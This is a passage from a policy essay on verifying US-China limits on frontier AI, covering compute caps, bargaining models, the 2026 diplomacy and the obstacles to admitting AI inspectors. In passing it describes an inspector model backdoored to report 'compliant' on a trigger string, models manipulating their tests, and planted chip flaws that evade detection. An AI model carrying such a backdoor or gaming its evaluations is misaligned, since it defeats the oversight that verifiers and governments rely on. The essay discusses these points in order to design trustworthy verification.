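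So inspectors of a research ban would have to watch people as well as chips. The draft treaty's writers estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview. Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties and stigma would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If AI systems come to do most of the research, he expects them to be easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but he also expects close monitoring of them to raise fewer legal and moral objections.

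An imperfectly enforced research ban may still be worth having. If it slowed the yearly gain in efficiency from tenfold to twofold, the fixed cap in the table would give some warning for 6.6 years instead of two. The parties should judge a ban by how much it slows these gains, because they will probably never be able to show that all forbidden research has stopped.

### How much certainty is enough

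Every check leaves some doubt, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty would need inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive inspection.

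A hypothetical example shows why science could not settle the matter. Suppose the seismographs leave 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors choose among them at random. If one tremor is a secret test, three inspections have a 6% chance of finding it and seven have a 14% chance. If five are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one are 28% and 55%. Whether seven inspections are enough depends on how many secret tests would matter militarily and whether a 55% risk of exposure would deter Moscow, and seismologists can't answer either question.

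Daley's general lesson, taken from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, is that technical evidence limits what a reasonable person can believe about a monitoring system, because instruments have known detection limits and measurable false alarm rates. Within that range of reasonable belief, politicians choose how much risk to tolerate, and some of them use real uncertainty to defeat a treaty they dislike.

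A state can muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large enough underground cavity, which makes the seismic signal much weaker. How much this would help a cheat depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of the test ban assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and argued that any remaining chance of evasion was reason enough to reject it. Supporters stressed how hard muffling a test would be and what would happen to a state that got caught.

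An opponent of a limit can always propose another way to evade it, since nobody can show that every imaginable evasion would fail. In AI, such objections may reinforce themselves. Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears espionage restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt, domestic critics cite the doubt to demand stricter verification, and stricter verification requires more access. He thinks AI tools could speed up the loop, because software that finds violations in compliance data can also extract secrets from it.

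The best defence is for the parties to agree on the standard before arguing about the evidence. Following Daley's questions about a compute threshold, the standard should state how large a violation the system must detect, with what probability and how quickly. For instance, the parties might require at least a 90% chance of detecting any undeclared run within seven days of its passing 10^25 FLOP. If detection took the full seven days, a violator using 100,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP would still need about 23 more days to finish.

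Under this standard, the system is defective if it detects only 60% of runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the parties have to fix it or stop claiming that it meets the standard. Showing that a state could hide a run of 10^23 FLOP doesn't reveal a defect, because the system isn't required to catch runs that small. Missing 10% of the larger runs isn't a defect either, since both governments knowingly accepted that rate. They may have had good reason to accept it, because a detection rate of 87.5% was enough to make cheating unprofitable in the example worked through with Coe and Vaynman's model.

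The standard works only if both sides believe the measured probabilities. Daley recommends tests against threats the parties specify in advance, with independent replication, stated margins of error and a panel that both sides trust to handle the sensitive results. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a compute threshold would be useless long before two decades had passed, so the parties would also need a fixed date for revising both the threshold and the standard.

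A research ban fits this scheme badly because ideas have no measurable size. The parties could measure experiments by compute instead, for example by requiring inspectors to detect any undeclared AI experiment on more than 8 H100-equivalents. That would give inspectors something to count, but by Barnett's figures, about half of the past innovations he studied would have fallen below that threshold.

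## Establishing whether rival governments want a limit

A government that expects to win an AI race may refuse to sign a limit, even if it is well worded and reliably inspected. Inspection can ease the fear that a rival will cheat, but it doesn't help when one side would rather race than have both sides hold back. Friedman makes this objection to Plan A, arguing that the United States and China might both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who gets to see frontier research, who sets the capability thresholds and who gains most after a slowdown.

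### When perfect verification is enough

A small model shows when this objection holds. Two states are developing AI, and one is ahead. If both race, there is some chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 20, and the leader wins 70% of the time because of its head start. If both hold back, there is no catastrophe and no winner, and the leader gets 60 and the follower 50. If only one state races, the risk of catastrophe is the same, but that state always wins if there is no catastrophe.

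The table gives the expected value for the leader and then the follower, at two estimates of the danger. For example, the leader's 53 is 0.7 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20).

| | 30% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60, 50 | 60, 50 |
| Both race | 53, 31 | 68, 40 |
| Only the leader races | 70, 14 | 90, 18 |
| Only the follower races | 14, 70 | 18, 90 |

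In the 30% column, without verification, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The leader gets 70 instead of 60 if the follower holds back, and 53 instead of 14 if the follower races. The follower's position is similar, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Perfect verification removes the last two rows, because each state would see the other start racing and would join in at once. That leaves holding back together or racing together. Both prefer to hold back, so there is a deal.

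In the 10% column, perfect verification removes the same two rows, but the leader still prefers the race, by 68 to 60. It races because it expects to win, not because it fears being cheated, so inspections can't change its preference. With these payoffs, the leader wants a limit only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above about 21%. The follower would sign even if there were no danger, since racing is worth at most 44 to it and holding back is worth 50.

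This differs from Coe and Vaynman's result that some agreement is always possible if monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing else, because their model assumes that an agreement saves the two states something, which they can divide as they like. In the 10% column, the two states together get 110 by holding back and 108 by racing, so an agreement gives them 2 more to divide. If the follower gave up 9 of its 50, perhaps in trade concessions, the leader would get 69 and the follower 41, and both would do slightly better than in a race. Below a danger of about 8%, racing is worth more in total because holding back delays the benefits of AI, so no division would leave both states better off than racing.

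The model also assumes that victory lasts. Suppose instead that the loser can soon catch up, so that winning is worth 65 and losing 55. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 56 to the leader and 52 to the follower. The leader would accept the original terms of 60 and 50, but the follower would refuse them, because the limit would preserve a gap that the race would probably close.

These figures are invented, but they show which beliefs matter. If AI systems soon improve themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months could become permanent, which makes the leader less willing to stop. Very fast progress also makes a catastrophe more likely, which makes both sides more willing to stop. A government could accept researchers' claims about the speed of progress and still race if it fears losing to its rival more than losing control of AI.

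### What the companies asked for

The people who build frontier AI have become more willing to call for a slowdown. Huamani and Chan reported in September that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said within days of each other that AI development needs to slow. They spoke after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning about the race towards self-improving AI.

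These calls are better evidence that insiders are worried about the danger than that the companies would accept a binding limit. Any of the companies could in theory slow down now, but each proposal depends on rivals or governments acting too. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, although OpenAI said it would wait while it continued its safety work. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks it is fair to ask whether the leading companies have competitive reasons for wanting the race to slow, but finds that suspicion harder to sustain after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

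The July letter from AI company employees is stronger evidence in one respect, since many signatories would lose money if their employers slowed down. But the signatories asked only for the tools for a slowdown, and they asked the US government, so the letter provides no evidence about demand in China.

Public opinion matters most in the United States, where a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Polls are a better guide to it when their questions mention the drawbacks of a limit. A voter who agrees that AI is moving too fast may change her mind when told that a limit would let China catch up, an argument senators would hear before voting on a treaty.

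In his September essay Amodei ranked the agreements that rival governments might reach. According to Huamani and Chan, the order from easiest to hardest is:

1. A ban on certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them.
2. Tests of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly run by a global standards body.
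3. A speed limit on AI systems that can develop improved versions of themselves.

The ranking fits the bargaining model. The leader gives up almost nothing by accepting a ban on helping terrorists build weapons, and testing means some delay and some loss of secrecy. A speed limit affects the lead itself. Only the speed limit is a limit on frontier development in the full sense, so success with the easier agreements may be weak evidence about whether the hardest one is possible.

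Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent.

Whether Amodei is right depends on whom the limit slows. If the leader improves its AI by 10 units a month and the follower by 6, the gap widens by 48 units in a year without a limit. A limit of 8 units a month slows only the leader, and the gap widens by 24. A limit of 5 slows both, and the gap stops widening. The leader keeps its lead in every case, which supports Amodei, but a limit reduces or eliminates the additional lead it would have gained. That additional lead matters little if AI progress brings steady gains, but a great deal if the first country to reach some level can dominate the others.

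The comparison with missiles is weakest here. A country with fewer missiles than its rival could still deter an attack if enough of them would survive to strike back. Nobody knows whether having the second-best AI would protect a country in the same way. If it would, both governments have much less reason to race, and Amodei's claim looks sound.

To get around this, Wagman proposes that the two governments negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause.

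In the model, a government that thinks the danger is 10% could sign this agreement because it would expect the limit not to take effect. If the warning signs did appear, its estimate of the danger would presumably rise, perhaps past the 21% at which it would rather stop. But the leader may be closest to victory at that moment, and so most tempted to ignore the signs. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and to hurt the cheater enough that complying is the better choice.

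### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month, and the White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The next exchange would take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcement and China's nearly identical one. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

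The Associated Press report on the summit, carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs but cited experts who thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating. That reasonably describes an incident channel, which helps a government that has lost control of a model warn its rival and may stop the rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. Such a channel does not require anyone to reduce AI development.

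Even the channel was still vague two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that it was unclear from public statements who would staff it, which incidents each side should report or what should happen after an alert. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, had listed such questions in October as work for the November round. It wrote that the two sides needed a shared definition of a major risk and rules on what to report, how quickly, and what to do if a side fails to report. It also wanted more countries to have a voice.

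That round may not have happened. The governments had announced no date by 17 November, and a week later Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced a session or its results by early December, though officials may have met without announcing it.

What November did produce was a third meeting of the year between the two presidents, on the 19th, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The news from it points in several directions:

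- On the day of the meeting, Trump said that the United States opposed global AI regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.
- On the 20th, back in Washington, he said that he and Xi had agreed to develop AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).
- The same day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), adds his view that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.
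- Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

These positions are compatible, since a government can oppose worldwide regulation, agree on a few safety rules with its main rival and still try to win. None of the statements mentions a cap, a pause or a speed limit. The agreement on military decisions restricts how the two countries use AI but leaves them free to develop it as fast as they can. Washington's stated wish to stay ahead makes it resemble the leader in the 10% column, although a president may bargain in private for things he rejects in public.

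Chinese officials talk more warmly about cooperation but have not asked for a limit either. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should prevent the misuse of AI, according to the official account in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). A few days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xinhua, 2026). Keeping AI under human control could justify a strict limit on self-improving systems or almost no restriction, depending on who interprets it.

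### The political case against Plan A

Plan A requires much more of both governments than anything they have discussed. Friedman reports that its authors individually give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the 48% assumes that both countries have signed, the chance that they sign and the agreement lasts a decade without serious impairment is about 2% to 8%. The authors would presumably give a narrower limit better odds.

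Friedman's main complaint is that the plan takes agreement between Washington and Beijing for granted. It offers China access to American algorithms, time for Chinese firms to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. These terms give Beijing good reasons to sign, but he argues that they are also the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. He concludes that verification cannot make a deal acceptable to a government that rejects how it divides the benefits.

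Friedman is right about verification, but he has not shown that every division would fail. In the model, a deal is possible at a 10% danger if the follower compensates the leader, and above 21% the leader needs no compensation. He would have to show that both governments consider the danger low, or that they have no practical way to pay each other.

The plan predicts that Chinese leaders will want a deal once they understand what superintelligence would mean. Friedman replies that they might understand this and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI in an international consortium that exposes sensitive research, constrains their military and weakens the Party's control. He points to China's long-standing commitment to technological self-reliance. Bessent's remarks offer some support. He said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence because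 it is building up its own chip industry. If so, Washington could not secure much restraint by offering more chips.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a related doubt about whether China would think it needed a deal. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and electricity generation. A confident rising power might expect to catch up and therefore refuse a deal, as the follower does in one version of the model.

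An AI Futures Project author conceded in reply that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or if its leaders did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he added that the United States would then be more likely to want one, since whoever is falling behind has more reason to. That is true, but both governments have to want a deal at the same time. The best moment may be when neither side is sure who is ahead, or when both have just had a serious scare.

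The essay's other objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. The plan describes in detail how each country would monitor the other's computing and how each could destroy it. But when the two countries disagree in the 2031 of the scenario about whether to allow a new training method, their presidents telephone, bargain, threaten and shout. The critic doubts that a government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing what steps would come before destruction. He also points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the opinion of a divided panel of experts. Either country might also use the threat of destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

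The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure. In his view, even research transparency and mutual vulnerability, with everything else left to case-by-case bargaining, would improve on the present. He may be right about the result, but the objection is about whether governments would sign, and a vague procedure makes signing look riskier.

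Other objections come from inside the two countries. Friedman argues that the plan assumes the American government can command industry as China's does, and that China is as open to audit as America. An American president would need Congress, the courts and private owners to go along. The plan also depends on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own demands, and on Canada and Mongolia agreeing to host data centres that are deliberately easy to attack. The essay also raises the concern that monitoring the data centres would give governments access to almost everything people do with AI. The reply was that Plan A would still work if far more of that use were exempt from data retention.

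Friedman prefers to build cooperation in layers. He would start with crisis hotlines, notifications, common tests for specific dangers, limited access to declared civilian data centres and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. The concessions would be reversible, and either side could withdraw after giving notice. This approach is closer to what the two governments are doing. But if danger grows quickly, the hard limit may come too late, because the easy layers before it could take years.

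### Acts that would show a government wants a limit

Agreeing to talk is weak evidence that a government wants a limit, because a government that wanted only good publicity or a calmer trade relationship would also agree. Better evidence comes from acts that would harm the interests of a government that did not want a limit.

| Subject | What a government might do if it wanted only a dialogue | What would show that it wants a limit |
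|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Propose a number, such as a training cap, that would bind its own leading companies |
| Incidents | Send warnings when it chooses | Accept a list of events that it must report, with deadlines |
| Its own companies | Urge them to be careful | Take the legal power to stop a training run and promise to use it if the rival does the same |
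| Inspection | Pay for research on verification | Open a working data centre to a joint trial |
| Price | Keep its chips, trade and technological lead off the table | Offer the rival something it values, or accept a smaller lead |

Compulsory incident reports would not limit development, but they would be the first duty in this area that either state could be caught breaking. The other acts in the last column are better evidence of whether a government wants a limit. A joint trial of an AI inspector at one data centre would also show whether officials fear inspection or the limit it would enforce. A government that admitted the inspector and then rejected every proposed cap would have shown that exposure to inspection was never its main objection.

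Some actions are ambiguous evidence of whether a government wants a limit. Tighter American chip controls could mean that Washington intends to win the AI race, or that it wants a stronger position before it bargains. Heavy Chinese spending on domestic chips might be preparation for a race or a precaution in case one happens. A company's public promise to slow down is weak evidence of what its government wants, unless officials offer to make the promise binding on the company's competitors.

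By early December neither government had publicly moved into the last column on any of these subjects. The incident channel could be the first to get there. 杨 and 王 reported that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for stable relations. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, as Ng (2026) also notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the plan names reportable incidents and deadlines, the two sides will have accepted their first checkable obligations on AI safety. If it also mentions a threshold for training or self-improvement, that would be the first public sign that they are bargaining over a limit.

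## Getting states to admit an inspector that foreigners trust

Even if two governments want a limit and agree on its wording, each must still let an AI inspector that the other trusts read the code and logs of its best laboratories. Each government's security service would treat the inspector like any other foreign equipment near its secrets. The service would ask who trained it, whose chips it runs on, what information it could take out, whether a rival could turn it into a weapon, and what legal authority it has to enter a private laboratory.

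### What a security service would object to

Nobody can yet read a language model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden instruction learned in training. The verifying state would fear that a developer had trained the inspector to answer "compliant" whenever a file contains a certain string of characters. The inspected state would fear an inspector that reports violations whenever its makers want a pretext. A model from either country would therefore worry the other. A third country would look more neutral, but few countries could train a model able to judge frontier research, and both sides would wonder whether the other had infiltrated the team that built it.

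The same problem is harder to fix in the chips. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, it is infeasible to check the entire structure of a leading-edge chip after it is built, because the techniques that might do so destroy the chip. Researchers have also planted a flaw in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuitry and can't be detected by ordinary optical inspection. A sealed computing environment is vulnerable too, because it proves which program it ran by signing a statement with a key inside the processor, and that proof is only as trustworthy as the processor's maker. China would therefore worry about an inspector running on Nvidia chips, as the United States would about one running on Huawei chips.

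Daley is less concerned about what the inspector's verdicts could leak, since they contain very little information, than about the records around them. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and a pattern of outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine these records with satellite images and data on power consumption, hiring and publications to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store everything and analyse it again years later with better AI, so the inspected state has to guess what future software will find in today's data.

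The fourth objection is that if monitoring equipment can stop a forbidden training run, whoever steals its keys or secretly built it can also stop a permitted one, perhaps on the first day of a war. China raised nearly the same fear about an American chip in 2025.

### The H20 affair

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI processor, for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The US government banned its sale to China in April 2025, then reversed the ban because, according to commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, it wanted China to stay "addicted" to American technology. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

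In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator relied on what unnamed American AI experts had said about Nvidia's technology. It also mentioned, accurately, that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reports that the regulator pointed to the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress had introduced in May. The bill would require location tracking in export-restricted AI chips.

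Researchers who design AI agreements also want chips to report their location. This feature would reassure both sides under a treaty, but it looked like a back door to one side when the other proposed to impose it. Building verification into American chips first and negotiating later would probably provoke the same reaction.

China's distrust, or at least its policy, hardened over the following months. The government discouraged Chinese technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips, citing security, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). In November 2025 it told new data centres that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators ordered those less than 30% complete to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign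 AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Early in 2026 China blocked imports of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. The first H200s arrived only in August, under licences that Beijing grants case by case. The American licences are thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

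Fear of back doors is not the only explanation for the H200 decision. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* lists the motives that observers suggested: security, a wish to help domestic chipmakers, and bargaining with Washington. A regulator protecting Huawei's sales would have acted in much the same way, so the decision is weak evidence of how much Chinese officials fear foreign hardware. It is better evidence that a government can refuse such hardware without proving that anything is wrong with it, even when its own companies want to buy it. Refusing an AI inspector would probably be easier, because no Chinese company would be asking for one.

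### What right the inspector has to enter

The last objection is legal. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. He appealed instead to "the independence and sovereignty of nations", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

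A limit could be compatible with this position if each laboratory took orders only from its own government, with the American government compelling OpenAI and the Chinese government compelling DeepSeek. Daley sketches such an arrangement, in which each state uses its own law to make laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters keep tamper-evident records. The states jointly govern a technical secretariat, which receives specified parts of those records, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for managed access (a visit under agreed restrictions) if something doesn't match.

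Inspection of private laboratories depends on domestic law, which a legislature can fail to pass, a company can challenge in court, and a later government can repeal. A useful test of whether a state has admitted an inspector is whether its law requires a named laboratory to produce, by a deadline, the records the other side selects, and penalizes refusal. Without such a law, a government can sign the agreement and then say, perhaps truthfully, that it can't make its companies cooperate.

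### Why a mixed data centre is so hard to open

Governments have allowed foreign inspectors near some very dangerous technologies and refused them near others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains much of this pattern with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether they are developed and deployed differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. The harder they are to tell apart, the more an inspector needs to see.

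The other variable is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration is high for cheap technologies with many uses. The more widely a technology is used, the more harm an inspection can do, because the inspector learns about much more than the banned item.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies into the four possible combinations. Some moved between combinations over time, giving 29 cases in total. The counts below come from their list of outcomes.

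| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | States reached agreements in 2 of 2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements in 3 of 6, such as nuclear and chemical technology, often with intrusive inspection |
| **Many uses** | Agreements in 16 of 16, such as aircraft and warships, 3 of them imposed on defeated countries. Most relied on spies and satellites or on restricted inspections | Agreement in 1 of 5, on biological weapons, without any means of verification. The failures include cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons |

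They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and satellites show how a technology can enter it. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, and the two countries agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it, and both economies had begun to depend on satellites. When the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet side wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to let Moscow check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information inspections disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk".

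Three rounds of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union over satellites failed, the last in 1987–89. Bad relations can't fully explain this, because in 1987 the same two governments signed the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which included detailed inspections.

A cloud company might use one data centre to answer customers' questions, train a new model and analyse intelligence for the defence ministry. All three jobs would run on the same kind of chip in the same racks, with much of the same software, and the operator could quickly switch a rack between them. An inspector who looked closely enough to identify the forbidden job might also see the customers' data, the company's training methods and the ministry's intelligence interests. The site belongs in the dead zone on both variables. Vaynman and Volpe put AI there themselves and expect efforts to control it to face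 "insurmountable challenges".

That forecast may be too pessimistic for a compute cap. Vaynman and Volpe were considering military applications of AI, where the inspector has to work out what a system is for. An inspector checking a cap only has to count operations, and a very large training run leaves physical traces. Daley therefore places frontier computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A research ban remains in the dead zone, because an inspector has to read the work to know what it is.

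Their evidence also comes entirely from weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out components such as microprocessors, so the classification of AI is an extrapolation, and five cases are not much evidence for a dead zone. They observe that no international agreement has limited the kinds of technology they left out, but they attribute this partly to states having had little to gain from such limits.

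A technology can also leave the difficult categories. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities for its missiles and its space rockets. The Americans asked to inspect both and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets, now larger, flew from well-known launch centres. Washington stopped demanding inspections and the two countries agreed on limits. The rockets' designers weren't trying to make arms control easier, but governments could try to make it easier with data centres.

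For technologies that stay in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with them instead of what they build. Other parties can then detect a violation by its effects, but only after the damage is done, which is usually too late for a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### How better analysis can make inspection harder to accept

Vaynman (2021) warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that technology which improves monitoring doesn't always make arms control easier, because states also worry about what else it collects. Daley describes a feedback loop driven by the same concern, in which states that fear spying restrict access, the restrictions leave other states in doubt, and those states demand more access. His example is a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size before it starts.

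Better AI analysis gives inspectors more certainty from less data, but the inspected state can't tell how many secrets its rival's software also extracts from that data. It therefore assumes the worst and restricts access further.

New software raises the highest safe detection rate only if it improves detection more than it improves spying. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, that rate was 62.5%, because spies and satellites alone achieved 50%, each further 10 points gave the verifying state 0.8 of military advantage, and the limit on that advantage was 1. If new software doubled the detection that the same records provide, from 10 points to 20, but raised the advantage from 0.8 to 2, each 10 points would bring an advantage of 1, and the highest safe rate would fall to 60%. If the advantage rose only to 1, each 10 points would bring 0.5, and the highest safe rate would rise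 to 70%.

Daley argues from the logic of the situation and from Cold War history, and he has no measurements of how quickly either quantity is growing for AI data. The anti-satellite talks fit his loop well, but the INF treaty does not, since the two sides accepted far more access than before without the process running away. He concedes that the loop can be slowed. He wants "filterability", which means that the inspected state can check for itself what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and disclosed. Engineers would test how much information leaks when a rival asks many questions and combines the answers with other data. He cites research that measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but none involved a hostile state.

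An AI inspector that releases only a verdict is an attempt at filterability, and it would help most by easing the fear of spying that starts the loop. It wouldn't limit what a rival infers from other sources. It may also add to doubts at home, because a senator who distrusts the inspector can't examine the evidence either.

### What states have accepted and refused

Under the INF treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). Both sides accepted foreign inspectors at the gates of working missile plants, which is more access than anyone has offered for AI.

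The conditions the two sides set for inspections are as informative as their decision to allow them. Inspectors checked what left the factory, and because the treaty abolished a whole class of missile, they only had to recognise a missile, not judge its purpose. Even so, according to Vaynman and Volpe, officials on both sides worried that inspectors would use their access to observe other weapons. The treaty ended the inspections after a set period, and each state then relied on its own intelligence.

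A frontier laboratory also has an exit that inspectors could monitor, because its models have to leave the building to reach users. But a laboratory would violate a compute cap or a research ban inside the building, and a state could gain a great deal from a forbidden model that never leaves.

West Germany's experience with nuclear inspection resembles the AI case more closely. During the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations in 1967, officials in Bonn feared that Moscow would send inspectors under international cover to steal the German nuclear industry's secrets. They accepted inspection anyway. Vaynman and Volpe give two reasons: nuclear plants reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces, and inspections let Moscow see that Bonn was not building a bomb, which gave it less reason to attack. The first reason applies much less to AI, but the second could apply if a government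 feared that its rival might strike its data centres.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has about 100 international inspectors, based in The Hague. Chemical companies were as worried about trade secrets as AI companies are now, and they won limits on what inspectors could do. An inspector who finds sarin has found a violation, because sarin has no use except as a weapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a cluster of AI chips, by contrast, can train medical models as well as cyberweapons, so the inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

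States have refused inspection most clearly in biology. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Governments negotiated for years over a protocol that would have added verification, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Inspection is difficult because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain many commercial secrets. According to Daley, disputes over export controls, commercial confidentiality and biodefence research also helped to defeat the protocol.

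This is also where a government first promised something like an AI inspector. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would help enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", a declaration that Fluegel (2025) calls unexpected. He offered no plan. The Americans submitted no working paper when the convention's members met in Geneva that December, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a report by an observer who has attended these meetings for 29 years. A senior American official listed ways in which AI could help, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but did not mention AI when he turned to verification in his final paragraph. The members' working group failed to finish its business, and Russia blocked the agenda of the main meeting. The promise is evidence that an American president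 finds the idea attractive, but the events of the next three months suggest that his administration had not worked out what it meant.

Political conditions have also worsened. New START, the last treaty that required the United States and Russia to let each other monitor their strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, 2026). Each year, governments that once hosted foreign inspectors beside their missile factories have fewer officials who remember how the inspections worked.

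### A party's inspector or a neutral one

Researchers at Uppsala University have catalogued 99 arrangements for checking compliance with arms control agreements between 1959 and 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues counted who did the inspecting. In agreements between two states, the parties used their own inspectors in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements among more than two states, they did so in about 53% of cases, and otherwise used a body created by the treaty (26%) or an existing organisation (21%).

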